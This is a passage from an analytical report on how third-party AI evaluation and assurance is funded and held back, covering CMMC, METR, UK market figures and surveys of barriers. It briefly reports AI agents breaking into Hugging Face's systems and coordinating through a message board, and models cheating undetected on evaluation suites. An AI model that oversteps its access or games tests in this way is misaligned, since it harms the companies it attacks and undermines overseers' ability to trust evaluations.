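Rodrik's point about self-fulfilling reversals applies at least partly here. Firms that doubted the mandate would last had reason not to hire, and a shortage of assessors would have forced the department to issue many waivers or disrupt its own purchases. But officials gave cost as their main reason for suspending the programme, and they might well have suspended it even with plenty of assessors.

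The suspension may not save contractors much. The department's chief information officer told DefenseScoop that its review received more than 1,100 responses. *CMMC Pause*, the compliance firm Hive Systems' summary of press reports, says respondents often complained about software licences, specialised systems, paperwork and confusion over which information needed protection. Some also objected to assessors' fees. Contractors still have to meet the 110 requirements, so they will still bear most of these costs.

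Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that in October the review's task force outlined several short- and medium-term options. These included a narrower restart of outside assessments, but there was no new deadline at the end of the month.

### Did early entrants lose money?

Many probably did on CMMC itself, though the evidence is indirect. A firm authorised by September 2023 waited at least 15 months for the programme to take effect. The Cyber AB told the department in August 2026 that its assessors had already been through a "protracted three-year federal rulemaking pause" and could not survive another long one unless certification continued during it. The Cyber AB depends on the programme, so it has a reason to stress the danger. *CMMC Phase II Has Been Suspended but Not Canceled*, an article by the software vendor Mathcraft, likewise says that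 revenue from mandatory assessments stopped overnight and predicts that some assessors will merge or change focus.

By a rough calculation, 2,000 assessments at $31,000 each bring in $62m, or about $560,000 for each of 110 firms over roughly a year and a half. Under the full mandate, 26,700 assessments a year would have brought in about $830m, or $7.5m a year per firm. The fee is an official estimate for small companies, and the work is surely not spread evenly. But a firm that hired staff in expectation of the larger sum and earned the smaller one would be in trouble, unless it could move them to other security audits.

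Some demand has survived the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* reports a survey in which most respondents already had second-level certification or were still working towards it, though the survey's sponsor, Redspin, is an assessor. Contractors still have reasons to get certified, because large defence companies often ask their suppliers for certificates and a false self-assessment can be expensive. In June 2026 a contractor called Logzone paid roughly $500,000 to settle allegations that it had reported a nearly perfect score that a government audit found to be far too high. A similar penalty for false safety claims would give AI developers a reason to buy outside tests even without a mandate.

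The department could have shared the assessors' risk fairly cheaply. Its contract with The Cyber AB involved no payment, and private firms built the capacity at their own expense. Each year, buying ten assessments from each of 110 firms would have cost about $34m at the official fee. The department would also have learned which of its suppliers were insecure.

### Clear requirements and unclear cases

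CMMC's requirements are much more specific than anything in AI testing, but officials still disagreed about how to apply them. The inspector general watched government staff assess three candidate assessors. One candidate had not defined the period after which it would disable inactive accounts, as the requirements specified. It had only two employees, and the staff passed it because they thought it met the intent of the requirement. The inspector general thought it should have failed. The agency that ran the assessments eventually agreed, but it rejected a similar criticism about a second candidate. Requirements for AI systems, such as "adequate" safeguards, will produce many more disputes of this kind.

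The inspector general also reviewed how The Cyber AB had authorised 11 firms. In four cases, nobody had verified that the person in charge of quality control was certified. The Cyber AB often relied on a company email address as evidence that key people worked for a firm. Accreditation gives buyers little information if the accreditor doesn't check firms carefully.

NIST also published a new revision of its requirements in May 2024, but CMMC still uses the previous one. Once the department adopts the new revision, updating the training and exam materials could take up to a year. An assessor's existing training would lose some of its value, but much less than if nobody had to buy an assessment.

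### A steadier scheme for security products

Makers of firewalls, smart cards and similar products use an older scheme, the Common Criteria. This international standard dates from the 1990s, when American, Canadian and European governments merged their separate criteria. The maker hires an accredited laboratory to examine the product. A national authority then reviews the laboratory's work and issues a certificate, which other member countries recognise within limits. Governments create much of the demand. The United States, for example, requires evaluated products in its national security systems.

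Laboratories can therefore expect their methods and customers to last. But evaluations are expensive, and approval commonly takes six months to a year. A certificate also covers a particular version of the product. If an AI developer released a new model every three months, it would have released three newer ones by the end of a nine-month evaluation.

The Common Criteria mostly provides a common language and method for evaluation. Separate documents called protection profiles set out the threats and requirements for each type of product. AI testing could copy this structure, with one profile for medical chatbots and another for coding agents, each revised on its own schedule.

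Assessors in both schemes have an easier task than AI evaluators. A CMMC assessor checks whether a company uses measures, such as multi-factor login, that security engineers already know are effective. AI evaluators often have to invent the test. CMMC therefore can't show how investors behave when nobody knows the right method. There are also tens of thousands of defence contractors to assess, but only a handful of frontier developers.

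The risk of a cancelled mandate applies more directly to AI testing. The assessors knew the method and the date on which customers would have to pay, but they still lost the mandate four months before that date. Evaluators hiring ahead of Illinois's 2028 AI audit deadline face a similar risk and are less certain what they will have to test.

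## Money, staff and tools in AI testing today

Defence assessors invested because they expected a rule to bring them customers. Most AI evaluators have no such rule to count on. In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised about $71m in commitments in six months, even though most of its work has no agreed standards.

There is no reliable total for spending on third-party AI testing, so the table gives examples of each source of money. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports the grant to Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems under control. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) and the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) report the British public money. Britain's technology department, DSIT, estimated the figure for specialised firms in *Assuring a Responsible Future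 for AI* (2024). The two start-ups announced their own figures in 2025.

| Source of money | Recipient | Amount | What it mainly pays for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philanthropy | METR | About $71m in commitments | Staff who assess frontier models |
| Philanthropy | Redwood Research | $36m | Research staff |
| Government | UK AI Security Institute | An extra £120m | Testing, research and technical standards |
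| Government | AI Assurance Innovation Fund | £11m | New assurance tools |
| Venture capital | Irregular | $80m | Security tests of frontier models |
| Venture capital | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | $15m | Standards, audits and insurance for AI agents |
| Customer fees | 84 specialised British firms | £360m of value added | Advice, training and technical tools |
| Free model access | METR, AVERI and others | Not published | Running the tests |

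These figures shouldn't be added together, because a commitment may cover several years, while value added is what firms produce in one year minus what they buy from others.

### Donors and their limits

The Audacious Project gave METR its first large grant. Other donors include people from the trading firm Jane Street, foundations such as Pew and Packard, and the UK AI Security Institute. METR takes no money from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. It earns a small part of its income by advising the European AI Office.

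Most of this money pays for people. METR's website names 25 technical staff and seven operations staff, besides its leadership and policy teams. If one evaluator costs $500,000 a year including overheads, $71m would pay for 47 evaluators for three years. Between March and June 2026, METR hired researchers from leading PhD programmes, gave some contractors permanent jobs and recruited an experienced chief operating officer. Most of these people would still be useful under almost any future standard, so donors have little reason, under the theory of waiting, to delay funding.

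Staff numbers still limit what METR can do. In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees workspace, equipment and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Placing a team of that size at each of the six companies that signed the White House accord would take 36 people, more than all the technical staff METR names. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR has too few people to check even Anthropic, and that Anthropic could revoke whatever authority METR has. More money would help with the staff shortage but would not prevent Anthropic from revoking that authority.

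Small teams can still do important work. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, three outside investigators spent six days on OpenAI's premises. MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes how they reconstructed the agents' message board from about 1,300 transcripts. The agreed scope excluded how the behaviour arose in training, so a larger team couldn't have investigated that either.

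By early November, METR's updates page listed eight reviews, evaluations and red-teaming exercises at named developers in 2026, six at Anthropic and two at OpenAI. The list omits some work, including the joint risk report that also covered Google and Meta, but it suggests that developers' willingness to take part matters at least as much as METR's budget.

Donations to AI testing may soon depend on AI companies' share prices. Alexander Berger, who runs the foundation Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add roughly $40bn a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares. Anthropic listed in November, raising about $81bn, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever*. Coefficient Giving made the grant to Redwood, one of the two organisations OpenAI brought in after the Hugging Face break-in. Stan warns that independent scrutiny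 of AI companies is coming to depend on those companies' valuations.

The $40bn is a projection for all causes. METR's rule would stop it from accepting gifts from current Anthropic employees, though former employees and outside investors could presumably give. But a serious AI accident could cut share prices and donations just when the public most wanted an investigation. Evaluators can protect themselves by holding reserves, which they would still need even with an agreed standard.

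### Two governments

The extra £120m for the UK AI Security Institute is probably the largest recent increase in public money for testing frontier models. HM Treasury did not give the institute's total budget or say how many years the increase covers. The decision came after security incidents involving OpenAI and Anthropic models had put governments under pressure to act, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

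HM Treasury expects the institute to develop technical standards as well as test models, so the government is paying partly for the standards that are missing. The institute therefore can't wait for a standard, as a commercial laboratory might.

Commercial assurance gets much less. The £11m innovation fund is meant to support new ways of assuring highly capable AI systems. According to techUK's *One year on*, the Centre for AI Measurement, led by the National Physical Laboratory, is now responsible for delivering the fund's aims. An earlier British scheme gave four teams a total of just over £500,000 to develop ways of auditing AI systems for bias. These sums could pay for useful prototypes, but not a national network of laboratories.

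The American centre, CAISI, is less secure. Its director, Chris Fall, resigned in July 2026 after three months, and the head of NIST took over temporarily (Bennet, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, 2026). In June, a House committee had advanced a bill to write the centre into law and authorise its funding (Roll Call, *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science*, 2026). A committee vote doesn't provide any money, and it is unclear how much CAISI spends, so an evaluator would be unwise to build a business around future American government contracts.

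### Venture capital and takeovers

Private investors have been most interested in red-teaming companies. Irregular, which tests frontier models' hacking abilities and defences, announced $80m of funding in September 2025. Larger companies have bought several similar firms:

- Cisco bought Robust Intelligence in 2024.
- Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI in 2025.
- Check Point agreed to buy Lakera in 2025.
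- F5 agreed to pay $180m for CalypsoAI in 2025.
- OpenAI agreed to buy Promptfoo, which makes open-source red-teaming software, in March 2026.

Red-teaming firms depend less on a standard than most evaluators do. If a tester makes a client's chatbot reveal customer records, the client can see why this matters without a standard. But when the tester finds nothing, the client faces the difficulty Akerlof described, because it can't tell whether the system is secure or the tester didn't try hard enough.

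Takeovers also make it safer to invest early, because investors may be able to sell the company before a standard is settled. In the earlier example of a $10m laboratory, waiting stopped being the better choice once the laboratory was worth $8.73m in the bad case. A security company that wanted the staff and software could pay part of that sum even if no law ever required the tests.

But a takeover can remove third-party testing capacity. Promptfoo's staff can't independently evaluate OpenAI's models once they work for OpenAI, although other companies can keep using the open-source software. The four security companies in the list remain third parties when they test a customer's chatbot, but they also sell protection against the faults they find, so they have a reason to exaggerate problems.

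Curi found in September 2026 that some firms were also competing to become the evaluators that governments and companies trust, with no federal rule to determine which would succeed. The defence contractor Booz Allen already evaluates AI systems for clients. Its head of AI, Eric Syphard, complained that many existing evaluations focus on performance and omit, for example, how often a model writes insecure software. This looks like the early entry that Kulatilaka and Perotti predicted.

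### What developers give instead of money

Frontier evaluators also receive free use of AI models, which accounts of funding rarely mention. Developers give METR large amounts of free access to their models. AVERI, an auditing nonprofit that Miles Brundage launched in January 2026, accepts credits for using models from six companies, including Amazon, Anthropic and OpenAI. It refuses cash from frontier developers and their executives, and it took no payment for a trial evaluation of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

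These credits can be worth a lot. If each run costs $20, the about 300 runs needed to catch a 1-in-100 fault cost $6,000 per task, or $6m for a suite of 1,000 tasks. An evaluator paying full price would probably run fewer tests.

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200m in credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, alongside £100m of public money. The lab is meant to detect biological threats rather than evaluate AI companies, but its funding shows how easily developers can match a government when they contribute access to their own models, which costs them less than the listed price.

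An evaluator that refuses a developer's cash but accepts free credits still partly depends on that developer. If the developer withdraws the credits, the evaluator has to raise money to replace them. Publishing the value of free access would at least let outsiders judge how serious that threat is.

The Gemini trial suggests that computing power isn't always the main expense. It used encrypted hardware so that Google couldn't read the test questions and AVERI couldn't copy the model. According to the technical report, the extra computing cost was below 5%, and the main expense was legal agreements and code review. Some of Google's code could not be inspected, and the partners published no safety score. Still, a standard contract and a reusable review procedure would make the next test cheaper, so agreeing on procedure could save money even without agreement on a pass mark.

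### The budget for shared tools

The UK AI Security Institute develops the testing package Inspect. A nonprofit, Arcadia Impact, maintains the accompanying library, Inspect Evals, which contained more than 90 sets of tests by September 2025. The library's users include METR, CAISI and the institute itself. Its maintainers had far less money than the organisations using it.

Arcadia Impact had done about £110,000 of work on the library since January 2025. It then asked the institute to pay for three full-time posts instead of 1.5. Budget limits and the need to pay VAT out of the contract reduced the number of posts to 1.2. The £53,000 contract for September to November covered about two-thirds of the engineering time Arcadia Impact considered the bare minimum.

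It asked donors for another $50,000 and got it. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the evaluator Apollo Research, gave $10,000 from a budget he could distribute. He thought a large funder should be providing hundreds of thousands of dollars, or even millions.

Users had reported crashing tests, misconfigured tools and undetected cheating by models, so many checked the code themselves. If ten evaluators each spent $10,000 on those checks, they would spend a total of $100,000, twice what Arcadia Impact had asked for. But each evaluator benefits from the library whether or not it contributes, so each would prefer that someone else pay.

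This shortage has little to do with waiting for a standard. The library is reusable and already had important customers, so under the theory it should have been an attractive investment. A standard could help by naming approved versions of the tests, but somebody would still have to fix them. The institute has since received more money, so the shortage may have eased.

METR used its own resources to build Hawk, a platform for running very large numbers of evaluations, and released it for others to use. At least one government unit uses it. This arrangement works as long as METR needs the software itself, but it leaves other users dependent on one nonprofit's priorities and donors.

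Evaluators also need tools and staff to protect what developers show them. METR reported in August that attackers had stolen a key giving access to public models and had later probed its systems. It believes the attackers obtained nothing sensitive. An evaluator that handles unreleased models will have to pay for security whatever the standards eventually require.

### What the British figures count

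The most detailed market figures come from Britain, where DSIT estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in 2024. They employed 12,572 people and added £1.01bn to the economy. These figures, which supporters of the industry often quote, cover much more than third-party testing.

| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| Specialists in AI assurance | 84 |
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms that also offer assurance | 182 |
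| Companies using AI that do assurance in-house | 33 |
| Total | 524 |

Almost half of these firms are developers or in-house users. The services include consulting, training and help with internal procedures as well as technical tools. A lawyer who advises a bank on its AI policy could count towards the total even if nobody tests the bank's software. The British figures exclude nonprofits, universities and research institutes, so they would leave out a British equivalent of METR.

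DSIT found that specialists and AI developers employed 96% of the AI assurance workforce. The other 215 firms employed about 500 people, or between two and three each on average. On this evidence, large professional firms had invested little in staff for AI assurance, though many may advertise it.

The 84 specialists are the closest match to commercial evaluators. They contributed about £360m, an average of £4.3m each, although most were small or very small businesses. An earlier government study found only 17. The increase probably reflects real growth, but the two studies' counting methods may have differed.

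The UK government's 2025 roadmap lists 524 companies in one place and 161 "UK-based" firms in another, and doesn't explain the difference. The larger number may include foreign companies that operate in Britain. If the 161 include all 84 specialists, there would be 77 other UK-based firms, but the roadmap doesn't confirm this.

The figures are also older than they look, and probably describe the market around the start of 2024, before most of the events that now dominate discussion of AI testing. Contracts Finder (2023), the government's list of contracts, records a £159,725 contract with the consultancy Frontier Economics for work on AI assurance from November 2023 to March 2024.

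### From £6.53bn to £18.8bn

In November 2024 the British government forecast that the AI assurance market could reach £6.53bn by 2035. Ten months later it raised the forecast to £18.8bn. Both forecasts start from a market of £1.01bn, so the increase reflects faster projected growth rather than a larger existing market.

The £6.53bn forecast in Frontier Economics' *Unlocking the growth potential of the UK's AI assurance market* assumes that the market keeps growing as it had over the previous five years, even with many existing barriers in place. That requires growth of about 18.5% a year from 2024. The £18.8bn forecast assumes that Britain overcomes the barriers to widespread use of AI, and requires growth of about 30% a year for 11 years.

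The condition in the second forecast concerns the adoption of AI across the economy. If far more companies use AI, demand for assurance may grow even if the quality of testing stays the same. Neither forecast isolates the effect of a standard, so the £12.3bn difference between them should not be treated as the benefit of fixing problems such as missing standards.

A think tank's estimate is easy to confuse with the official £18.8bn. The Social Market Foundation's *AI assurance market could generate over £18bn a year* promotes a paper that put the possible benefit to Britain at more than £18bn a year by 2030, five years earlier than the official estimate's date. The paper starts from an expected global market of $276bn. The similarity between the two estimates is not evidence that either is right.

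Existing demand should matter more to an investor than potential demand. DSIT estimated that potential spending exceeded the market's current turnover by between £1.08bn and £5.05bn. That range is too wide to support a decision about how many laboratories to build. Customers might also spend the money on advice or let developers do the testing.

### Testing beside AI development

The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* put the value added by the British AI sector at £11.8bn, about twice the previous year's £5.8bn. The £1.01bn for assurance equals about 9% of the 2024 figure or 17% of the 2023 figure. The comparison with 2023 may be fairer because of when Frontier Economics did its work. Neither percentage measures the share of AI spending that goes to testing, because much assurance is advice and many developers could appear in both studies.

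The expected yield of the levy that Koivula and Tlaie proposed implies capital spending of roughly $20bn to $100bn at each leading frontier developer. METR's $71m would be between 0.07% and 0.36% of one developer's capital spending. Most of that spending goes on chips and data centres, though, so it is a poor guide to how much developers spend on safety.

A comparison with what developers spend on their own safety testing would be more useful, but no sound figure exists. That spending is hard to separate from product development costs, since the same engineers may test a model both to make it more useful and to find dangerous behaviour. Even a complete figure wouldn't show how much outside testing is enough, because an independent check can cost much less than the original work. In Gujarat, for example, engineers re-measured only a sample of plants.

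### Growth before standards

Donations to frontier evaluators, public spending on testing institutes and venture investment in red-teaming have all grown without agreed standards for testing models. This growth is strong evidence that some funders will invest before standards are settled, but much weaker evidence that unsettled standards don't reduce investment.

Certification has developed more slowly. DSIT found no fully active certification schemes for AI assurance in Britain in 2024. In September 2025 the national accreditation service was still running a pilot for firms that certify companies' AI management systems. This is consistent with a lack of standards holding certification back, because a firm can look for dangerous behaviour without a standard but can't certify that a company meets one that doesn't exist. Weak demand could also explain part of the delay.

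METR was able to hire, and the number of British specialists rose. But techUK's *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step* reports that the British sector still has no agreed description of the skills it needs and no professional body to uphold standards. Employers can pay people to do the work before they fund a qualification in it, particularly if they train those people themselves.

Several other things changed while investment was growing. Models became more capable, which made the possible harms more serious and easier to believe. Illinois passed its audit law in July 2026. Anthropic then promised to admit outside evaluators, and the White House accord created an expectation that other companies would use them. Any of these could have increased investment even if the lack of standards was holding it back.

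The Hugging Face incident probably isn't the main reason METR raised $71m. It raised the money over the six months to mid-August, and the investigators agreed their terms with OpenAI only on 29 July, so donors would have had to react within weeks. The incident could more easily have influenced the British government's decision in October.

Suppose evaluators would normally have received $100m in a year, and rising concern about dangerous models doubles that to $200m. If missing standards then discourage 30% of the investment, evaluators receive $140m. The missing standards have cost the field $60m, but an observer who sees 40% growth may conclude that standards don't matter.

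Donors fund testing to learn whether a model is dangerous, and governments fund it to protect the public, so neither needs to recover the cost by selling tests. Growth in their spending is therefore a poor guide to whether a bank would lend to a commercial laboratory. Venture investors do want a return, but they have favoured red-teaming, where customers can recognise at least some good results on their own.

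A better test would compare two groups of commercial firms. Those that certify AI management systems now have an international standard and a route to accreditation, while those that test models have neither. Both groups face the same incidents and boom in AI. If certifiers' spending on staff and equipment grew faster than testers' after accreditation became available, standards would be a plausible cause, although demand for the two services might also have changed at different rates. The British figures don't allow this comparison because they combine the two groups.

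## What evaluators, buyers and investors say holds them back

When researchers ask people in AI assurance what is holding the field back, most mention missing standards, weak demand or both, but few explain how the two are related. Most respondents sell assurance, buy it or campaign for more of it, so investors' views are mostly second-hand.

### Evaluators who start from scratch

In July 2026 Fathom, a nonprofit that wants governments to license private AI verifiers, published interviews with people who evaluate AI systems. The three it quoted all sell evaluation or audit services. Chowdhury said that having to define a good result with every client makes it hard to take on more work. With a standard, evaluators could build tools and tests once and use them for many clients.

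Suppose an engagement takes 60 working days, and the team spends 20 of them deciding what to measure. If a standard cut those 20 days to five, the same team could do a third more engagements. But Chowdhury would prefer a standard that sets goals for every evaluation, not one that prescribes exact tests. That would probably save fewer days, because somebody would still have to turn the goals into tests for each product.

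Brown would build accreditation first, to help clients find competent evaluators. He also wants specialist insurance for AI auditors. He has a stake in how accreditation turns out, since BABL AI itself trains and certifies auditors (Groves, Winecoff and Bogen, *Going pro?*, 2025).

For that study, the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Center for Democracy and Technology interviewed 15 auditors, model evaluators, and specialists in standards and training between November 2024 and February 2025. The interviewees agreed that the field needs common standards but disagreed about who should write them. Several thought their own organisation was the best choice. Some would accept a flawed standard to get started, while others feared that it would reduce assurance to paperwork. One complained that a company could meet some criteria in ISO/IEC 42001 by doing almost nothing or an enormous amount.

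Most expected regulation and commercial pressure to be the main forces turning assurance into a profession. One suggested making annual audits compulsory in 2027, which would leave a couple of years to build the field. This person evidently thought a firm date would attract evaluators before the methods were ready.

Another interviewee said that the methods for evaluating autonomous agents are "80% non-overlapping" with those for existing generative models. By comparison, the 2021 redesign of the American defence department's cybersecurity scheme dropped about 15% of the test. If the 80% figure is even roughly right, new technology is a bigger threat to evaluators than a typical change of standard.

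### Investors at second hand

The most direct statement about investors comes from a workshop Fathom held in Paris in February 2026. According to Fathom's *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance*, panelists said venture capitalists hesitate to invest because the market hasn't shown it can scale. They also said industry demand was too weak, largely because assurance isn't visible enough. Fathom's summary doesn't quote any investors.

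Chowdhury's account suggests one reason for the hesitation. Without standards, each engagement is custom work, so revenue grows only as fast as the staff, which is unattractive to venture investors. This is plausible, but the panelists blamed weak demand on poor visibility, and venture investors have backed red-teaming companies without waiting for a standard. These investors may prefer software companies to consultancies.

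In Canada, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *AI Certification Working Group Report 2024* (2024) lists three separate gaps: limited demand, minimal investment, and doubts about whether forthcoming standards were ready.

### Buyers who don't know what to ask for

The largest survey of potential buyers suggests that many know too little about AI testing to be waiting for a standard. DSIT commissioned the online survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries for its 2024 report. Of those surveyed, 98% were familiar with risk assessments, but only 35% with red-teaming. Awareness has probably risen since then, particularly after this year's security incidents.

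*Industry temperature check* (2022), from the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), is unusual in ranking the barriers. The Centre, then a government unit, held interviews and ministerial roundtables and ran an online survey. It asked respondents to pick the three most pressing barriers to using AI assurance and standards in their own sector. The table shows six of the 12 barriers ranked.

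| Barrier | Recruitment | Finance | Automated vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of knowledge or skills | High | High | High |
| Lack of demand | High | Medium | High |
| Lack of signposted best practice | Not identified | High | High |
| Regulatory uncertainty | Not identified | High | Low |
| Difficulty choosing a technique or standard | Low | Medium | Low |
| Complexity of standards | Not identified | Low | Low |

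The skills problem here was mostly that companies' own staff didn't recognise the risks of AI or know how to reduce them. That is a reason for weak demand, but it is little evidence of whether evaluators can hire.

Regulatory uncertainty was a high priority only in finance. The result for recruitment is doubtful, though, because fewer people from that sector may have responded, and CDEI's discussion of recruitment lists regulatory uncertainty among the key barriers. The exercise also dates from December 2022, days after ChatGPT launched, so respondents mostly had older kinds of AI in mind.

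CDEI also found "considerable hesitancy" among potential customers about spending money on techniques or standards that might not fit future regulations. This is some of the clearest testimony that people are waiting for the rules, but an evaluator would see only weak demand. CDEI added that customers found it hard to choose between evaluators because their methods were inconsistent.

More recently, Wahl (2026) similarly describes many organisations as being in "wait-and-see mode" until regulation becomes clearer, in *What It Will Take to Fix the AI Assurance Market*. He works for the insurer Armilla and was summarising a report that a colleague had contributed to through a workshop.

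Partnership on AI's *Demand and Incentives for External AI Assurance* says demand comes from regulation, liability or market expectations, and will grow as the quality of assurance improves. Standards could help improve quality, but they wouldn't make anyone liable for harm or require anyone to buy a test.

Partnership on AI also polled people at a workshop it ran with Britain's National Physical Laboratory in Glasgow in March 2026. Pratt reports in *Can Assurance Help Build AI Systems That We Can Trust?* that 52% of attendees counted low demand among the biggest gaps in the field. Asked how to increase demand, 46% of 76 respondents chose legislation and 41% chose greater transparency, such as registers of AI uses and incident reporting. The difference is only about four people, so the poll is weak evidence that legislation would work better.

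Some buyers already do their own testing. For *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security*, Karner, Knack and colleagues (2026) held 15 interviews with government representatives and companies between August and October 2025. They found that security agencies had built their own assurance teams when the outside market was new, and that these agencies still do most of the work themselves. If other large customers do the same while standards remain unsettled, some of their demand for testing may never reach outside evaluators.

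The armed forces and police rely more on outsiders. The police hired the National Physical Laboratory to test live facial recognition for accuracy and bias. But one interviewee said people in defence see assurance as "standing still and thinking about the problem". Karner and colleagues also found that slow procurement, lack of funding and difficulty sharing information reduced demand. A new test standard would do little about slow procurement or lack of funding.

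### Britain's four barriers

In September 2025 the UK government identified four barriers to third-party assurance, drawing on an economic analysis, commissioned research and roundtables with industry, regulators and assurance providers.

- **Quality.** Customers can't easily tell which services are good, and technical standards are still developing.
- **Skills.** Evaluators struggle to find people who combine technical, legal and governance knowledge. Firms train auditors themselves because useful courses are scarce and expensive.
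- **Access to information.** Clients worry about confidentiality. If they don't know what an evaluator needs, they also worry about revealing too much.
- **Innovation.** Britain has few forums for joint research on assurance, and market incentives to invest in new methods are weak.

Weak demand isn't on the list, but DSIT had planned separate measures to raise demand in its 2024 report and left supply to the roadmap.

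The lack of standards contributes to more than one of these barriers. An agreed list of what evaluators need to see could make clients less nervous about giving them access, though it wouldn't help with a client that prefers secrecy.

The government considered accrediting assurance firms but thought the market wasn't mature enough to benefit fully. Firms offer such varied services that general requirements would be hard to write, and an accreditor would have few standards to use. Certifying firms' methods seemed premature too. It could suggest that experts agree when they don't, and make it harder for firms to change their methods as knowledge improves. Small firms might also be unable to afford certification.

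The government chose to develop a profession first. A consortium would write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and could later certify or register individuals, perhaps starting with auditors. But a skills framework also requires agreement on what evaluators should be able to do, and Groves and colleagues found little agreement on how to apply the necessary skills. One of their interviewees said many experienced evaluators "don't need another certification".

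Brown and the government therefore disagree about what should come first. The government is right that an accreditor can't check whether a firm follows a standard that doesn't exist. But an accreditor could still examine a firm's independence, record-keeping and staff, and approve its methods one at a time, as OSHA can for electrical laboratories that test new kinds of product. That would give buyers some of the help Brown wants without requiring a standard test.

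### Singapore's pilot

In February 2025, Singapore's AI Verify Foundation began pairing evaluators with organisations that use generative AI. The foundation's *What's next?* lists what the participants asked for: training, testing standards, accreditation of testers, and cheaper and simpler testing tools.

The participants wanted a system's test results to be the same whichever tester examines it. Yifan Jia of the testing company AIDX asked for standards that would make results from different tools comparable. Nicolas Miailhe of PRISM Eval complained that testing is costly and complex for organisations without large security budgets or much expertise.

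Weak demand wasn't one of the main themes, but the pilot was unlikely to reveal it because the foundation had already matched the evaluators with clients. The requests are better evidence of what evaluators need once they have work.

The foundation responded cautiously, supporting consultation on voluntary guidelines for testing four risks: made-up answers, undesirable content, data leaks and vulnerability to attack. Evaluators could build reusable tools for these risks while methods for testing other risks remain unsettled.

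### Counting the complaints

The table shows which obstacles are prominent in each body of testimony. A dash means an obstacle isn't prominent, though someone may have mentioned it. The last column involves some judgement.

| Testimony | Standards | Demand | Access | Skills | Liability | Independence | Role of missing standards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CDEI | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | – | Partly a cause of weak demand |
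| Schwartz Reisman Institute | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | – | Separate barrier |
| DSIT | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | – | Separate barrier that limits supply |
| Groves and colleagues | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly a separate barrier |
| UK government roadmap | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | – | – | Separate barrier |
| AI Verify Foundation | Yes | – | – | Yes | – | – | Separate barrier |
| Karner and colleagues | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | – | Not prominent |
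| Fathom workshop | – | Yes | – | – | – | – | Not prominent |
| Partnership on AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – | Partly a cause of weak demand |
| Fathom interviews | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | Separate barrier that limits growth |

Standards feature in eight of the ten rows and demand in seven, but these aren't ten independent opinions. Brown spoke both to Fathom and to Groves and colleagues. Gemma Galdon Clavell, who runs the audit firm Eticas, took part in the Ada Lovelace study and in Fathom's workshop. DSIT's research also informed the government's roadmap. *Pathways for Operationalising AI Assurance*, by Resaro, a testing company that asked for accreditation in Singapore, summarises Partnership on AI's findings.

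Weak demand looks like the largest obstacle for commercial evaluators, because evidence from buyers supports what sellers say. Missing standards probably come second. They make some buyers hesitate and evaluators' work harder to reuse. Access and skills are harder to rank, though access is probably the more serious problem in frontier testing, because evaluators can train staff but can't force a client to open its systems. Liability and independence come up less often, although an insurer or a frontier developer might rank them higher.

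This ranking could easily be wrong. People who sell assurance have a reason to blame missing rules for weak sales, rather than their own prices or quality. Established firms may also welcome accreditation because it would keep out competitors. But these interviews leave out firms that considered AI testing and decided against it. Unsettled standards may have discouraged those firms most, in which case the interviews understate the effect. These biases need not cancel out.

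### A survey that would separate the causes

A better survey would start with investors who have turned down AI testing companies, and with cybersecurity firms, electrical laboratories and accountants that could have entered the market but didn't. Researchers should draw names from investment records and accreditation registers, since volunteers are likely to have strong opinions about standards. The survey should also include existing evaluators and their customers.

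The first questions should be about real decisions: what the firm last considered building, how much it would have cost, when the firm postponed or rejected the plan, and what reason was recorded in its board papers. Those papers would show whether an investor who now blames standards was worried about something else at the time.

Researchers could then ask each respondent about several hypothetical investments of, say, $5m. They would randomly vary whether a standard exists, whether customers must buy tests, whether access is guaranteed, whether trained staff are available, who is liable for mistakes and who chooses the evaluator. Suppose 20% would invest with neither a standard nor a mandate, 25% with only a standard, 45% with only a mandate and 75% with both. A standard would then add five percentage points if testing were voluntary and 30 if it were mandatory. Researchers cannot detect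 a pattern like that from the existing surveys and interviews.

The survey would need about 360 answers for each version of the offer to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share willing to invest. Comparing four versions would take about 1,440 answers, or 180 respondents judging eight offers each. The number of respondents would have to be somewhat higher, because one person's answers tend to be similar. Britain has too few specialist firms for this, so the survey would need to cover several countries.

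Respondents can easily promise to spend a hypothetical $5m. Researchers should return two years later and compare those answers with actual spending, especially in countries where a standard or mandate has since been introduced.

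## AI audits required by law before methods were agreed

New York City passed a law in 2021 requiring companies to buy AI audits before anyone had agreed how to do them. The European Union followed in 2024 and Illinois in 2026. These laws give investors rough natural experiments, because demand changed while the standards stayed unfinished, although enforcement, access and the number of customers also differ.

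### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144 bars employers from using certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. An employer must publish a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

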